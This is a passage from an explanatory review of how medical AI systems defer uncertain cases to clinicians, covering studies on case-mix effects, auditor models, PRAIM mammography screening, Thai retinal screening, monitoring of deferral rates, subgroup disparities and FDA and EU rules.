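Deferral can also change people's decisions by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first examined which chest X-rays three deferral methods hand over when the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with the condition. If the test images had the same prevalence, roughly one in seven or eight deferred X-rays would show a collapsed lung, compared with one in 31 among all X-rays.

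They then tested how an unbalanced mix affects people. 226 people without specialist training classified 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group received equal numbers of each type, and in the other two groups one type made up 90% of the images. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
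|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | About 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | About 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.)

People did better on whichever galaxy type was rare than on the common one. Earlier studies of visual search, including mammography, had found the opposite, that people missed rare targets more often. Pesenti and colleagues favour an explanation from research on multiple-choice exams, where students who have answered "A" several times in a row start to doubt themselves and switch. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since the group that saw 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, as if they expected a fairly even mix.

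The evidence about streaks is weaker. In an exploratory analysis, Pesenti and colleagues found that when people in the unbalanced groups changed their answer from one image to the next, the new answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. But this could happen even if streaks influenced no one. In the 90% smooth group, "smooth" answers were right about 98% of the time and "non-smooth" answers only about 20%. The longest runs were mostly of "smooth", so people usually ended them by answering "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. The researchers' model allowed for differences between images, which may partly correct for this.

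### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Streaks are unlikely to explain the missed treatments in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Each clinician saw only three patients with a withheld prediction, mixed at random with three others, and the withheld conditions were present about as often as they were absent. Even if the galaxy result did carry over to a hospital, clinicians would raise more false alarms rather than miss more treatments, because most deferred X-rays would still be from healthy patients.

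Clinicians may instead have taken a withheld answer to mean "no disease", since many are used to alerts that appear only when something is wrong. The diagnoses fit this explanation well, because with abstention clinicians missed more conditions that were present and wrongly diagnosed fewer that were absent. The treatments fit less well. A general lean towards "no" should have reduced the share of unnecessary treatments, but in the August 2025 version it was 38% without AI and 40% with abstention.

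Another possibility is that the predictions still on screen drew the clinician's attention. If the AI gives pneumonia a high score and withholds its score for heart failure, a clinician may settle on pneumonia and stop looking. Jabbour and colleagues point out that their participants saw some of the AI's predictions for a patient but not others, while the wildlife experiment had only one prediction to show or hide. This could explain why the deferral message helped in one study but not the other, although the two also differed in task, expertise and design.

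If clinicians interpret a withheld answer as "no disease", they should miss more withheld conditions regardless of what else the AI shows. If the visible predictions distract them instead, the extra misses should occur mainly in patients for whom the AI reports another condition. Splitting the existing data this way would be an easy first test, though 28 withheld predictions on 23 patients may be too few to distinguish the two explanations.

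Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that abstention made the cases seem harder, which pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, and they cite research linking such thinking to more diagnostic errors. Perceived difficulty did rise, but only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale. The explanation also seems weak because Bondi and colleagues attribute an improvement to nearly the same mechanism, in which people try harder on a case they believe is difficult.

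### Suppressing predictions that may mislead

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) estimates the benefit of hiding AI predictions that are likely to mislead clinicians. In the study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI cases with and without AI. The AI improved their performance, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with its help. The researchers then used a statistical model to find the range of AI outputs most likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding predictions in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

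Clinicians did the readings with and without AI, but the 41.7% was calculated rather than observed. Hiding the predictions would remove about 19% of all the mistakes made with AI (0.455 × 0.417) if it caused no new ones. It could cause new ones because some of the hidden predictions would have been right, and clinicians might have used them to correct their own errors.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also simulated the clinicians' reactions. An auditor model is a second model that predicts which of the main AI's outputs are likely to be wrong or uncertain, so that the system can hide them. The researchers used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The main AI predicted which patients would die or need intensive care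 within a day (the triage task) and which would return within 30 days (the discharge task).

The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, and rules simulated how they would respond to the AI. A simulated clinician changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than she had predicted. She always accepted such a warning for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. When the auditor hid a prediction, the clinician's original decision stood.

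The table gives AUROCs for a realistic AI. The last column shows the best of three auditors.

| Task and hospital | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Every prediction shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

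The discharge task was the only one where hiding predictions worked better than showing them all, and there the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In Boston, ignoring the AI would have worked even better. Hiding predictions was the best option in only one of the four rows, even though the auditor was chosen after the results were known. The clinicians' discharge scores are surprisingly high for a decision made as much as a month before the outcome, so the outcome labels may partly reflect the decision itself.

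The bigger problem is the rule that the original decision stands when the auditor hides a prediction. This leaves out any effect that hiding a prediction has on clinicians' behaviour, which is what Jabbour and colleagues set out to test. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert. They also warn that, over time, clinicians who learn that the system hides its bad predictions may trust the visible ones more, and then follow incorrect ones when the AI's accuracy drifts and nobody has updated the auditor.

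### Possible remedies

Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues still missed more treatments even though the study included some obvious remedies. The knowledge check explained what abstention meant, and the survey asked for a separate likelihood for every condition, so no clinician could skip one for which the AI withheld its answer. Both measures may have helped, but every clinician in the abstention group had them, so the study can't show how much. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training as a next step.

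A system could also hide all its predictions for a patient whenever it withholds one. That would prevent the visible findings from drawing attention away from the withheld one, but it would also hide many good predictions. In their study, 41 of the 107 better predictions were for the 23 patients who had a prediction withheld. No experiment described here has tested this approach with clinicians.

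Clinicians could instead record their own answer before learning whether the AI has one. The message then could not influence that first answer, though it might influence a revision. The pilot of guided deferral on spinal scans used this order, but it did not test what happens when the AI gives no prediction.

Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, or designing deferral rules that account for how the balance of cases affects human accuracy. They tested neither. A warning could backfire if a clinician who knows that most deferred X-rays are healthy starts to miss the few that are not.

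Bondi and colleagues directly compared different messages, but they tested lay people on a wildlife task. Brown and colleagues propose a clinical trial with three groups of clinicians. One group would see every prediction, one would see only the predictions that pass the auditor, and one would see none. To measure the effect of the message itself, the trial would need a fourth group, for whom the system hides the predictions that fail the auditor without telling them.

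## Running a deferral system in a clinic

The largest live test of decision referral was PRAIM, a study of German breast screening that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025).

Vara's AI tagged exams as "normal" when it predicted with high confidence that they showed no cancer. Its safety net warned radiologists when they called an exam normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. The AI showed radiologists nothing for the exams in between. Two radiologists still read every exam, so no exam was left to the AI alone.

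### What PRAIM found

For each exam, radiologists chose whether to use the viewer that showed the AI's output. The AI group consisted of exams for which at least one of the two readers used this viewer. Some radiologists used it to read the exams tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for suspicious images. This left the control group with more of the difficult exams.

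Eisemann and colleagues therefore changed their analysis plan to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read each exam, giving most weight to readers who used both viewers. The adjustment changed the results considerably.

| Outcome | Raw: AI group | Raw: control | Adjusted: AI group | Adjusted: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
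| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no significant change in recalls. In the raw figures, the gain in detection is less than half as large and recalls are higher with AI. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the claim that AI finds more cancers without more recalls depends on it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, they found a difference of only 0.8%, though its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. A randomised trial would have avoided this dependence on adjustment.

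About 60% of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

The safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 exams. The radiologists changed their answer on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings they rejected were also right.

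Among exams tagged "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 exams in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists less careful, or they may have moved the few suspicious-looking exams to their usual viewer. The cancer counts are also small enough for chance to explain much of the gap.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided all the tagged exams alone. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But they had not yet counted interval cancers, so this calculation leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

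The Swedish MASAI trial randomised nearly 106,000 women, but it tested a different rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the trial's AI sent exams with a low or intermediate risk of cancer to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. Exams that the AI rated almost certain to show cancer were therefore read by more radiologists than ambiguous ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This is strong evidence that AI can safely reduce double reading, but it doesn't show that an AI can safely decide cases alone, because a radiologist still read every exam.

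### Rejected photographs in Thailand

An AI that withholds too many answers can make a clinic slower. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system that checked retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 Thai clinics. Nurses had previously sent the photographs to a specialist, and typically waited one to two weeks for results on those that looked normal. The AI could answer within minutes.

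*Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) reports that a deep learning model rejected 21% of eye images as ungradable, although human readers found them acceptable. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't take time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and rejections frustrated them when they thought the eye was healthy.

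More than 21% of patients may have been affected. If each patient had one photograph per eye and rejections were independent, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected image (1 − 0.79²).

A clinic can't ignore patients whose images the AI rejects. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* notes that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. That figure comes from images that human readers couldn't grade, so the share is probably lower among patients whose images only the AI rejects.

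*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a change the researchers made to the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patients' records, whereas the system had previously referred all of these patients automatically. This avoided some unnecessary journeys but gave the specialists more work.

### Setting the deferral rate from staff capacity

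Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of these patients each year. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a Thai study of 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed referral because of eye disease, ungradable images or poor vision. At that rate, a programme that met the national target would refer about 850,000 people a year. Each specialist would have to see 17 of them every working day, on top of existing patients.

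A breast screening centre can plan in the same way. Suppose it performs 100 exams a day, each deferred exam takes 2.5 minutes to read, and its radiologists have a total of two hours a day for deferred exams, which is enough for 48. If the AI defers 48% of exams on average, deferrals will exceed 48 on nearly half of all days. If it defers 40% on average, they will exceed 48 on about one day in 25.

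The centre can then set the deferral penalty in Chow's rule according to its capacity. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 gave a deferral band from 2.5% to 50%. If that produces too many deferrals, the centre can raise the penalty until the expected number is within capacity. At 0.7, the band narrows to 3.5% to 30%. The patients dropped from the band are those for whom a clinician's reading was worth least under these penalties.

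With the higher penalty, the AI decides some cases that it would otherwise defer, because the clinic is short of staff. If a clinician's time is really worth 0.5, those cases would be better deferred, which is a reason to hire more clinicians.

Suppose a new scanner raises the deferral rate from 40% to 60%. The centre now receives 60 deferred exams a day but can read only 48, so after a five-day week it has a backlog of 60 exams. It should arrange extra readers or accept a delay until it has recalibrated the AI. It should not narrow the band to clear the backlog, because nobody yet knows whether the AI's scores are valid on the new scanner.

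### How many cancers a safety check needs

Before letting the AI decide exams alone, a centre needs to know what share of cancers the AI would wrongly clear. If it clears none of 300 known cancers, the centre can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. At a true share of 1%, the chance of clearing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

At 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, a clinic would need 50,000 exams to reach 300 cancers. A typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, so it would take about two years to reach that number. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 475 cancers, or 79,000 exams.

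PRAIM was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate of how often the AI misses cancers. Of the 2,881 cancers found across both groups, the AI had tagged 45 (1.6%) as "normal". This counts only cancers that screening found, so the true miss rate must be higher if the AI also tagged some interval cancers as normal.

Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, makes the test better and yields more cancers per exam. According to *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, prevalence was 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that counted them, compared with 0.64% to 0.71% for screen-detected cancers alone. At 1.22%, about 25,000 exams would include 300 cancers, but those studies followed women for one or two years to find the interval cancers.

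### Patients for whom deferral works less well

When an AI defers some patients to clinicians, a fall in its overall error rate can hide a rise in one group. Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another, and defers 200 from each. The deferred patients include 70 of the errors in the first group but only 30 in the second. Among the patients the AI still decides, the error rate falls from 15% to 12.5% overall and from 10% to 3.8% in the first group, but rises from 20% to 21.3% in the second.

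Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Models trained to be about equally accurate for every group did not have this problem.

Newer clinical results from PRAIM are somewhat reassuring. Cancer detection was 12% to 23% higher with AI in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round, although several of the confidence intervals included zero. But radiologists read all these exams, so the results don't show how safely the AI could have decided exams alone in each subgroup.

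Clinics also need to check deferral rates by patient group, because extra appointments burden patients. Retinal pigmentation, for example, differs between ethnic groups and may affect image quality, so an AI could reject more photographs from some groups than others. Unequal rates may still be appropriate if the AI is less accurate for some groups. In the English mammography simulation, CoDoC deferred women over 70 more often because the AI was worse at reading their exams.

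*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that using a separate deferral rule for each group can equalise several error rates across groups in the cases the model decides. This may mean deferring some cases in which the model is confident. It also doesn't guarantee equal error rates once the deferred cases are included, because the clinicians who decide them may treat the groups differently. The paper's data came from criminal justice, but a clinic would face the same problem.

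The sample-size problem is much worse for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the women screened and has the same cancer rate as the rest, finding 300 cancers in that group takes 500,000 exams in total.

### Monitoring after launch

Experts consulted about retinal AI by NICE, the British health advisory body, recommended continuous performance audits (*Expert comments*). Having radiologists reread a random sample of the exams that an AI cleared is a poor way to find missed cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 exams tagged "normal", so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none that they could find. Rereading could still reveal cruder failures, such as incomplete images.

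Matching the AI's decisions to later cancer diagnoses would find more misses, but only after a delay. Rereading more of the exams just below the AI's threshold would find misses sooner if they cluster there, but it wouldn't find misses far from the threshold.

The deferral rate gives a much faster signal. With 500 exams a week and a normal rate of 40%, chance alone should push the weekly rate outside the range of about 33% to 47% only about one week in 370. An alarm set at those limits would almost certainly catch a jump to 60% within a week, but would take about four weeks on average to catch a rise to 45%. Real rates vary more than this calculation assumes, so alarm limits should be based on the clinic's own records. In a French eye screening network, human graders found 9.84% of images ungradable on average, with a range from 8.2% to 12.0%, according to *Instant automatic diagnosis of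 diabetic retinopathy* (2019).

A fall in the deferral rate should also trigger an alarm, because the AI may have started making wrong predictions with high confidence. The centre should track the rate separately for each scanner and check it after every software update. PRAIM's software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models.

Clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases is harder to monitor. A centre with 25,000 exams a year would have about 150 cancers. If ten radiologists shared these equally, each would read about 15, too few to tell whether one radiologist's sensitivity has fallen from 87% to 80%. The centre could pool the radiologists' results or add stored exams with known diagnoses to their worklists.

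There is some evidence that clinicians' skills can decline when they use AI. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies without AI after they began using it routinely. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. In a deferral system, clinicians would need those unaided skills for the hardest cases.

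### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a clinician to review every AI result. Sánchez describes an autonomous retinal system that met its FDA targets in a trial of 900 people, with no specialist checking its results at the point of care. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers report the statistical uncertainty of their performance results, check performance by patient group and, where relevant, test clinicians and AI together. A manufacturer that expects to change its thresholds can ask the FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022.

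The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. It doesn't require an uncertainty score or a clinician's review for every case.

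These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, the EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, as Vara did by tracking its AI's predictions live during PRAIM.
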